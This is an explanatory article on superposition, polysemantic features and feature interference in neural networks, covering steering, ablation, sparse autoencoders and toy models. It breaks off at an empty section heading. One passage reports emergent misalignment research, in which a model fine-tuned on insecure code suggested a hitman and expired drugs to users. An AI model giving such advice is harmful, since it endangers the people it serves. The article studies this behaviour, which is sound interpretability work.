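# Superposition and polysemantic features as a cause of unintended value spread in neural networks

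## Features, directions and what it means for a value to spread

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is insecure code" or "is morally wrong", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. When developers adjust one behaviour of a language model, others sometimes change too, and overlap between directions is one possible reason. Another is that the network uses one broad feature for things that people would consider separate.

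Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that the networks store extra features in overlapping directions. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to large networks.

### Directions in activation space

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, and we can measure how far the arrow reaches along any direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer that represents the Matterhorn with an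 arrow that reaches far along the directions for "pyramid", "peak" and "symmetry".

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. It holds that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ

Here h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input (zero if the feature is absent), and wᵢ is its feature direction. Only the step from feature values to h is linear. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The classic illustration of linear structure is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this well-known example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of word vectors scored 75% on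 a test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The hypothesis is false if it means that networks represent *all* features as single directions. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Some represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral, and one type of recurrent network encodes token position in concentric layers. If the hypothesis means only that *some* features are directions, it is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one feature, one model, one layer and one dataset. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. When researchers looked for the board position inside a model trained on Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones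 from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

Researchers have been fairly successful at finding moral and social features as directions. The survey lists truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning among those found, each in particular models. Treating values as directions is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but researchers still need to check it for the specific value and model they are studying.

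### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer, usually a layer where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would produce such neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show why with a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

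A layer with two neurons, A and B, can represent two features, "insecure code" and "French text". If each feature has its own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for "insecure code" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "French text". Neuron B now rises for either feature, and neuron A rises for "insecure code" and falls for "French text", so both neurons are polysemantic. The two directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Pushing the activations along "insecure code" therefore leaves the reading for "French text" unchanged. Turning up neuron B alone would change both readings, because that moves the activations along the neuron's axis instead of a feature direction. So a neuron that responds to both insecure code and bad advice is not, by itself, evidence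 that changing one feature will change the other.

The overlap that matters is between the feature directions themselves. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to define superposition, with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and some decoder must be able to recover each feature from the activations to within a stated error. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even if no features could be recovered from it.

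Networks almost certainly have more features to represent than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B must choose among more than 128,000 vocabulary items using 4,096 numbers, and that the image classifier ResNet-18 separates 1,000 classes using 512. As Shi and colleagues point out, having more directions than dimensions guarantees that at least one pair overlaps. It doesn't determine which pair, so the directions for code security and medical advice might still be perpendicular.

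### What counts as a value, and as spread

Here, "value" covers how a model rates things and which behaviours it favours. Researchers can measure both without a theory of what the model wants. To measure ratings, they can ask the model how morally good or how economically valuable something is and compare its answers with people's, as in *Value Entanglement* (2026). To measure behaviour, they ask open-ended questions and score the replies.

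Value spread occurs when a change in how a model evaluates or acts on one concept carries over to concepts nobody meant to change. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every account on the machine alter the copy. When asked about unrelated things, the fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Incoherent answers did not count,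 so the figure does not simply reflect a model that training had broken. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

### Steering, ablation and probes

Steering means adding a vector v to a model's activations h while it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which raising a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model's output focus more on the bridge.

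An off-target effect of steering is a change in a behaviour other than the one steered. Some off-target effects come from the vector rather than from how the model arranges its features. If the dishonest texts used to build v were also rude, then v contains some rudeness, and steering with it will make the model ruder even if the model keeps honesty and politeness completely separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination, which complicates what follows because its effects on behaviour look the same as those of overlap.

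Directional ablation instead removes the part of the activations h that lies along a direction v. If v has length one, h becomes h − (v·h)v. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, it must have depended on that direction. Refusal is the standard example. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single direction controlled whether a model declined harmful requests.

A probe, like the one that located the Othello stones, is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept they have named in advance. A successful probe shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that the model uses it, since probes can detect many properties of the input even in networks with random, untrained weights, as Shi and colleagues note. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation.

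### Two overlapping features, or one shared feature

Two quite different things might have happened inside the model that learned to write insecure code and began to give malicious advice.

A model might have two features, one for insecure code and one for malicious advice, with unit-length directions w_a and w_b and a cosine similarity of c between them. If fine-tuning pushes the activations along w_a by α, the reading along w_b rises by αc. This rise is called interference, and with c = 0.3 it is three tenths of the push.

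Or the model might have a single feature, something like "the assistant means harm", which shows up as insecure code in one setting and as malicious advice in another. Strengthening that feature through code would then strengthen it for advice as well, without any leakage between features.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, list proposals of both kinds for emergent misalignment, and describe the one based on superposition as complementary to the others. Betley and colleagues think several results point to shared features, including those in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). That paper singles out a "toxic persona" direction, which responds most strongly, in the training text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered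 individual features of this sort in four open models. Turning one up made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also brought misaligned models back almost to normal. These effects are strong, but they don't settle whether the features are shared, because a direction that changes many behaviours could be one shared feature or could just happen to lie close to many separate ones.

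The two accounts disagree on whether an edit can change one behaviour without changing the other. If there are two features, such an edit exists. Pushing along w_a − c·w_b instead of w_a leaves the reading for malicious advice unchanged, while insecure code keeps 1 − c² of the push, or 91% when c = 0.3. Ablating w_a at the same c leaves malicious advice with 91% of its own reading. If there is only one shared feature, any edit to it that changes the code also changes the advice, and ablating it should remove both. The contrast fades as c grows. At c = 0.9 only 19% of the push remains, and two features that close are hard to distinguish from one. These figures also hold only for readings at one layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may remove a small effect on the other behaviour or amplify it.

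The accounts also differ on which other behaviours should change. If features overlap only because of how the network packs them, the effects should be scattered, as likely to alter French grammar as to produce bad advice, and the pattern will probably differ from model to model. A shared feature should instead produce changes with a recognisable theme, and different kinds of harmful training data should strengthen the same direction.

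A theme in the spread is weak evidence that a single feature caused it, because two separate features will also produce a themed spread if related features lie close together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts share dimensions because they are related. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier steering research for attributing off-target effects mostly to random superposition and hardly looking for a pattern in them.

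These possibilities are compatible. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, correlated features sometimes merged into one, so there may be a gradual path from overlap to a shared feature. A single model can also have room for both. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) describes a direction for general misalignment and a second direction for the narrow behaviour alone, which was found by adding a penalty term to the training. The general solution had a lower loss, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning arrives at it.

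### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

All these tests only work once someone has found the features. Researchers have to name a feature before they can train a probe for it, and "toxic persona" is not an obvious one to look for. The main tool for finding unnamed features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few if the model uses superposition.

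An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the basic design they are:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + d

The encoder turns the activations h into a list z with one number for each unit of the dictionary. These units are called latents, and ReLU sets any negative number to zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of D, each scaled by its latent's number, to form ĥ, its reconstruction of h. The column that belongs to a latent is its decoder vector, and b and d are constant offsets. Training minimises

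‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on latent activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any given input. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest latent values.

Apart from the offset, the decoder deliberately has the same form as h ≈ Σ fᵢwᵢ. Ideally, each decoder vector matches a feature direction and each zᵢ matches a feature's value, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. It favors reconstructions with a low sparsity penalty, and the directions that minimize the penalty may differ from those the model uses. One latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than two active latents for "red" and "triangle", regardless of how the model represents them. Such pressures can break one feature into several narrower latents (feature splitting) or keep a general latent inactive on cases that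 a more specific one covers (feature absorption). Circular features also fit badly, since each latent contributes along a single line.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and neither number is a count of the model's features. Good evaluation scores are limited evidence that an SAE has found those features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This is why they call the units latents and keep the word "feature" for what the model represents. The "toxic persona" is a latent, number 10 in its dictionary. Steering with it changes the model's behaviour, but it would take further evidence to show that the model represents that direction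 as one feature.

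## How overlapping feature directions interfere

A network can work well even when its feature directions overlap, because its later steps filter out most of the interference. Whether a change to one concept affects another therefore depends on the overlap and on this filtering. The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* is small enough to show both with simple arithmetic.

### The toy network

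The network takes a list f of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, adding a bias bᵢ, and setting any negative result to zero. Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data to resemble what they believe about real features. Each value is either zero, with a fixed probability called the sparsity, or a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its squared error in the training loss, Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)².

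Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which now comes from every other active feature instead of just one. As before, adding αwⱼ to h changes the reading for feature i by α times the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, which is the cosine similarity if both directions have length one. For real networks, Shi and colleagues add a third term for the part of h that the features don't account for.

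Overlap limits how well a researcher can edit one feature without changing others. When only two features overlap, the researcher can angle the push so that it doesn't affect the second. When features outnumber dimensions (n > m), the other n − 1 directions usually span the whole space, so no push is perpendicular to all of them. The researcher can still protect up to m − 1 other features of their choice.

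Without the ReLU, the network would gain nothing from superposition. Its loss would come down to two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows with every overlap, whether positive or negative. The best solution is to represent the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest.

The ReLU changes the second term. On an input where only feature i is active, with value 1, the error on feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds no error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, the correct value. A small positive overlap also adds no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel it.

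The trained networks used this once the data were sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of differing importance. On dense data it represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

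### Why rare features can share dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p².

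A network that used the dimension for only one feature and always output zero for the other would have an error of p. At p = 0.01, that error is 0.01, compared with 0.0002 when the features share the dimension. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly. In the same case, the best linear prediction of f₁ from h explains only half of f₁'s variance, no matter how rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 99% at p = 0.01.

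Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, named two kinds of interference between overlapping features in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, and the network has to avoid mistaking the absent one for a weakly present one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the network has to recover both. If each feature is present with probability p, alternating interference happens with a probability of about 2p and simultaneous interference with a probability of p². In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda notes that if two opposite features are each present 1% of the time, sharing a dimension is useful 2% of the time and fails 0.01% of the time.

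Alternating interference is also much easier to filter. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that a simple threshold can separate a high reading, which means the feature is present, from a low one caused by its neighbour. With simultaneous interference, the network has to treat medium and high readings alike while separating both from low ones, which common activation functions do badly. Gurnee and colleagues argue that how much sharing a network learns depends on how the harm from each kind of interference compares with the benefit of representing a feature. The benefit and the harm from alternating interference both grow in proportion to p, so their ratio is the same for rare and common features. The harm from simultaneous interference grows with p², so it almost vanishes for rare features.

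In some arrangements, no filter can remove the interference. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The ReLU readout is exact when only one is active, but when all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so h is the same as for an input with no features.

Interference is worse for features that vary in degree than for features that are either on or off, because a small true value looks just like leakage from a large value elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues give the phrase "social security" as an example of a feature that is easy to store in superposition, since it is either present or absent. Whether a text is in French is harder, because a model may have to add up many small clues. Moral wrongness seems closer to the French case. If so, training may favor representing it with less overlap with other features than a rare phrase has, though this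 is a guess from toy models.

Features can share directions with little interference when they are rarely active together, but steering makes them overlap more often. Researchers often add the steering vector at every token, so the steered feature is always on. If features are active independently with probability p, the chance that the steered feature coincides with a given other feature rises from p² to p, a hundredfold increase at p = 0.01. Steering therefore regularly produces combinations that almost never occurred in training and that the filter handles worst.

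### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows how a filter that works on ordinary inputs can fail when someone intervenes. Its five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, so each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the two features on the far side.

Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1 and the others are absent. Before the bias, its neighbours read 0.309 and the far features read −0.809. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings just below zero, and the ReLU sets all negative readings to zero. Only feature 1 then has a nonzero reading, 0.69.

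Now suppose a researcher adds 3w₁ to an empty input. The interference triples, but the bias, which was large enough to cancel the interference from an activation of 1, stays the same. Each neighbour's output is therefore 3 × 0.309 − 0.31, or about 0.62.

| | Cosine similarity with feature 1 | Reading when feature 1 has value 1 | Reading after a push of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.69 |
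| Each neighbour | 0.309 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Each far feature | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |

A reading of 0.62 is nearly as high as the 0.69 a neighbouring feature has when it is fully present. Later layers of such a network would respond as if three features were active, although the researcher pushed only one.

The bias of −0.31 is a simplification. In the trained pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found a slight negative bias and somewhat longer feature directions, which make up for the lost signal. Scaling the directions and the bias together raises the 0.69 to 1 and the 0.62 to 0.89, so their ratio stays the same.

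This kind of spread has a threshold. The neighbouring features stay at zero until the push reaches about 1, then rise linearly, reaching 0.31 at a push of 2 and 1.24 at a push of 5. A researcher who tested only pushes below the threshold would conclude that the features were independent.

The threshold blocks interference only for features that are absent. If a neighbour is present with value 1, its output is normally 0.69, and a push of 1 along w₁ raises this to 1.0. All of the interference gets through because the neighbour's own signal already exceeds the threshold. Off-target effects should therefore be larger on inputs that already involve the other concept. For example, steering a model towards rudeness might not affect its honesty on a question about cooking, but might still change its answer when the honest reply is awkward.

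A push along w₁ can remove a far feature entirely. If the far feature is present with value 1, a push of 1 takes its reading to 1 − 0.809 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Directional ablation has a similar effect. On an input that contains only a far feature, removing the component along w₁ reduces that feature's reading from 0.69 to about 0.04, even though feature 1 was not active.

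*Toy Models of Superposition* reports an experiment that supports the general point about filters. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes designed to do as much damage as possible, limited to a tenth of the input's average size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Steering adds a lot of one feature and interferes with many others, whereas these attacks add small amounts of many features so that the interference accumulates on one. Training the networks to resist the attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much of this applies to real networks, where there are good explanations of such attacks that don't involve superposition.

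Large models may also not arrange their features in a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group perpendicular to the rest. Pushing one feature in such a network would strongly disturb a handful of others and leave hundreds untouched. But they think there is a good chance that these shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues note that a similar model with a different loss tends to form one large block instead of small groups.

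The toy network also only stores features and reads them back. This makes it a fair model of the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Researchers often steer models there. But inside the layers, neurons compute new features from old ones, and several features may share a neuron during the computation. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the nonlinearities in this computation add considerably more interference, in ways that researchers don't fully understand.

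### How much overlap chance produces

In a space with many dimensions, unlike in two, randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular. In m dimensions, the squared cosine similarities between a unit vector and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m, and the typical overlap (the size of the cosine similarity) is about 1/√m. This is 0.021 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives the same 1/√m for networks that represent many more features than they have dimensions. In its trained toy models, the most important features were nearly orthogonal and the less important ones overlapped more.

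This gives a baseline for judging measured overlaps. If a model held 100,000 features in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. A value of 0.3 would be more than 14 times the typical overlap, so two features with that similarity are almost certainly not that close by chance. One possible reason is that they occur together and the overlap helps the network, which researchers call constructive interference. The baseline assumes that the directions are spread evenly over all the dimensions. If the features were crowded into 100 of them, the typical overlap would be 0.1.

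A network with more features than dimensions can rearrange the overlaps between feature directions but cannot eliminate them. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least n(n − m)/m. The pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, meets this bound exactly, at 7.5. With 100,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, each feature's share of the minimum averages about 42. If nothing filtered the feature readings, a push on a typical feature would slightly change the readings of the others, and the squares of those changes would add up to at least about 42 times the square of the push.

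Filtering should remove most of this interference. If k features are active with value 1 and have random directions in m dimensions, their combined interference has a typical size of √(k/m), because the positive and negative contributions partly cancel. A useful filter must already remove noise of that size. A push of strength α adds about α/√m to the reading of another feature, so it matches the ordinary noise only when α reaches √k. With 50 active features, that is about seven times a normal activation. A push of 3, which was enough to break the filter in the pentagon, would add less than half the ordinary noise here.

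If features overlap only by chance, moderate steering should change thousands of features slightly, with hardly any clear change in one particular value. Very strong steering could push many features past their thresholds at once, which would probably cause a general loss of quality. Developers worry about one recognisable value moving along with another, which requires overlaps well above chance or a shared feature.

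### Interference between weights

Features affect each other across layers as well as within one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose results they call very preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that if two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features are in superposition too. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection from one feature to another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. Some virtual weights are useful to the network, while others, called interference weights, exist only because there are too few dimensions to keep the features separate.

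In the original toy network, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries connect each feature to itself, as the network is trained to do, and the off-diagonal entries are overlaps between different features. In the pentagon, the interference weight between neighbouring features is 0.309.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's weights and those of an ideal, larger network without superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The two definitions can give different results, and both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

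Their experiments suggest a way to recognise accidental spread. They trained two toy networks on the same task from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An off-target effect that appears in several independently trained models is therefore unlikely to come from accidental packing. This test is weaker for networks trained to the end, whose interference weights became more structured but still did not fully agree between networks.

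A weight's size is a less reliable guide to whether it is useful or just interference. Olah and colleagues also built a harder toy task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which useful weights and interference weights covered the same range of sizes, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Interference weights connect features by accident. Some researchers tentatively think that alignment studies can probably ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than the others. This assumption makes sense for studying what a network has learned to do, but it is riskier for predicting what happens after someone edits the network, because an edit can spread through an accidental connection as easily as through a useful one.

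### A connection that is large and almost never matters

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real language model with one layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To find features inside the layer, they used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input. They then wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs as a separate number, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million of these "virtual weights".

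For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Nothing in that data would lead a model with room for a separate weight for every pair of tokens to learn this one. In this model, thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions, and "utions" happened to end up in a direction that "IN" raises.

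Other parts of the network push "utions" back down, so the prediction stays correct. Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as how much it changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction. They define its helpfulness as how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

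Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million weights raised the loss on held-out text by only 0.01 nats, from 3.38 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. So harmful connections are common in this model, but together they do little damage on text like its training data. Harmful connections are also hard to identify. Some of the largest weights of a feature for the endings of French and other European words were to Arabic script and were interference, while the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text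 were useful.

Training had pushed the model's most influential weights in helpful directions, and the accidental weights rarely affected its output. If the same is true of large models, interference will seldom disrupt an unedited model.

Steering is another matter, because effectiveness depends on the data as well as on the weight. For a weight w from a feature to an output token, it is

½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

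where s is the activation of the feature and p is the probability the model gives to the token. A weight can be large and still score close to zero if the token is never plausible when the feature is active. This is why "utions" did no harm.

Steering raises s. Tripling s multiplies the effectiveness of all the feature's outgoing weights by nine, both useful and accidental, so the useful ones still dominate. The weights' relative effectiveness can change when p changes. If the intervention or an unusual prompt raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, p(1 − p) grows about 900 times, and a weight that never mattered before may start to matter. These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation for small changes, but they show that a low score on training text doesn't guarantee a low score on a steered model.

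How often this happens is unknown. Turner and colleagues took all their measurements on text of the kind the model was trained on, with no steering and no fine-tuning. Their model also has a single layer, so errors can't grow or fade in later layers. Researchers could repeat the measurements with a steering vector added. This would take fairly little compute on a model this size, since a single pass over the text gives the effectiveness of every weight. If the same 70% of weights still made almost no difference, accidental connections would be an unlikely route for value spread, at least in small models.

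## Why related concepts lie close together

In trained language models, features that occur in the same texts tend to have overlapping directions. A change to one concept is therefore more likely to affect related concepts than unrelated ones, whereas the 1/√m baseline assumes that overlaps are random.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argues that superposition does not fully explain how features are arranged. If feature directions overlapped only because dimensions are scarce, a two-dimensional map of them should look random. Real maps show clusters of related features, and the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order.

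Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether SAE latents that are active together also have similar directions in Gemma 2 2B. Using 50,000 documents, they recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents that tended to be active together, without using their directions. One group responded mostly to code and mathematics. These groups matched groups based on cosine similarity 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's group from its decoder vector, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random vectors.

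These figures rule out chance, but they are much weaker evidence of how close two particular concepts will be, because the groups were very broad. Some of the pattern may come from the SAE, which can split one feature into several similar latents. Li and colleagues leave open why the pattern arises.

### When interference helps

The toy features in the previous section were independent, so interference from one gave no information about whether another was present. If two features usually occur together, interference from one is evidence that the other is present.

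Suppose two features always occur together, with the same value, and share a single dimension, where both have the direction 0.71. When both have value 1, h is 1.41, and the reading for each feature is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct without a ReLU. Half of that reading is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other. But adding one unit of the first feature alone raises both readings by 0.5, and no edit to h can change one reading without changing the other.

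Prieto and colleagues looked for this kind of constructive interference in a network trained on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop-words such as "the". Each training sample was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy network from the previous section to compress and then rebuild about 1.6 million of these lists. The features were the words themselves, so the researchers knew every feature and could read its direction from the weights, whereas in a language model they would have to estimate both.

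When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network gave it a reading of only 0.2 instead of the correct 1. When the input contained other words, those such as "December" supplied much of the difference. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", interference from the other words brought the reading closer to 1. When a text mentioned every month, which is poor evidence of Christmas, the months' contributions nearly cancelled out.

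The network relied even more on context to reconstruct "Beatles". It could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but explained more than half of the word's variance in ordinary text. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU mostly suppressed the false reading. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore work together on the same feature.

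Steering breaks this arrangement because pushing the activations along the "December" direction adds evidence for "Christmas" even when the text is unrelated to Christmas. As in the pentagon, a strong enough push can exceed the bias.

### Tight bottlenecks and weight decay

Networks rely more on constructive interference when they have few dimensions for their features. For a linear network at its best solution, Prieto and colleagues write the interference on feature i as

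interference = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − errorᵢ

where the error is the part of fᵢ that the network fails to reconstruct. If the feature values vary along no more than m independent directions, the error is zero and the interference is proportional to the feature's own value. In the two-feature example, ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.5, so interference supplies the missing half. Real text only comes close to this condition, which is why some filtering is still useful.

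A network needs smaller weights when it relies on correlations between features than when it relies on filtering. Filtering requires each feature direction to have a length of about one, so the squared lengths of n directions add up to about n. With correlations, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of as much as 10,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large squared weights, therefore favours the solution in which related features overlap.

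In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features with circular correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the geometry. Shi and colleagues make the same point and add that frequently co-occurring features may need separate directions if the network has to distinguish them.

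In the network trained on Wikipedia text, this pressure made the word directions form clear semantic groups at 200 dimensions, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. A group of science words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

The network placed even the words it reconstructed badly near related words. It seems to have represented them mainly through directions they share with those words. If a language model represents a rarely discussed moral concept the same way, steering that concept would mostly shift related concepts. More frequent concepts may be easier to separate. As the network grew wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

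### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by what it takes to recover a feature. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a weighted sum of the activations still recovers its value. It is in non-linear superposition if recovery needs an additional step, such as a ReLU. The two rare features that shared one dimension in the previous section were in non-linear superposition.

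The months were in linear superposition. No two were perpendicular, but a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The cutoff for successful recovery was half of the variance.

A linear readout has no threshold, so even a weak edit to one feature changes the readings of features that overlap with it. In an idealised model where the 12 months are evenly spaced around a circle, an edit that raises January also raises February by 87% as much and March by half as much, leaves April unchanged, and lowers July by the full amount. In real networks, the representations of months also differ along other dimensions, which should reduce these effects.

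Clusters and circles also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and in networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. But the transformer's task was to list the words it had seen so far. Training a network to predict the next word might produce different overlaps, for example by bringing features together because similar text tends to follow them.

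### Shared contexts are enough

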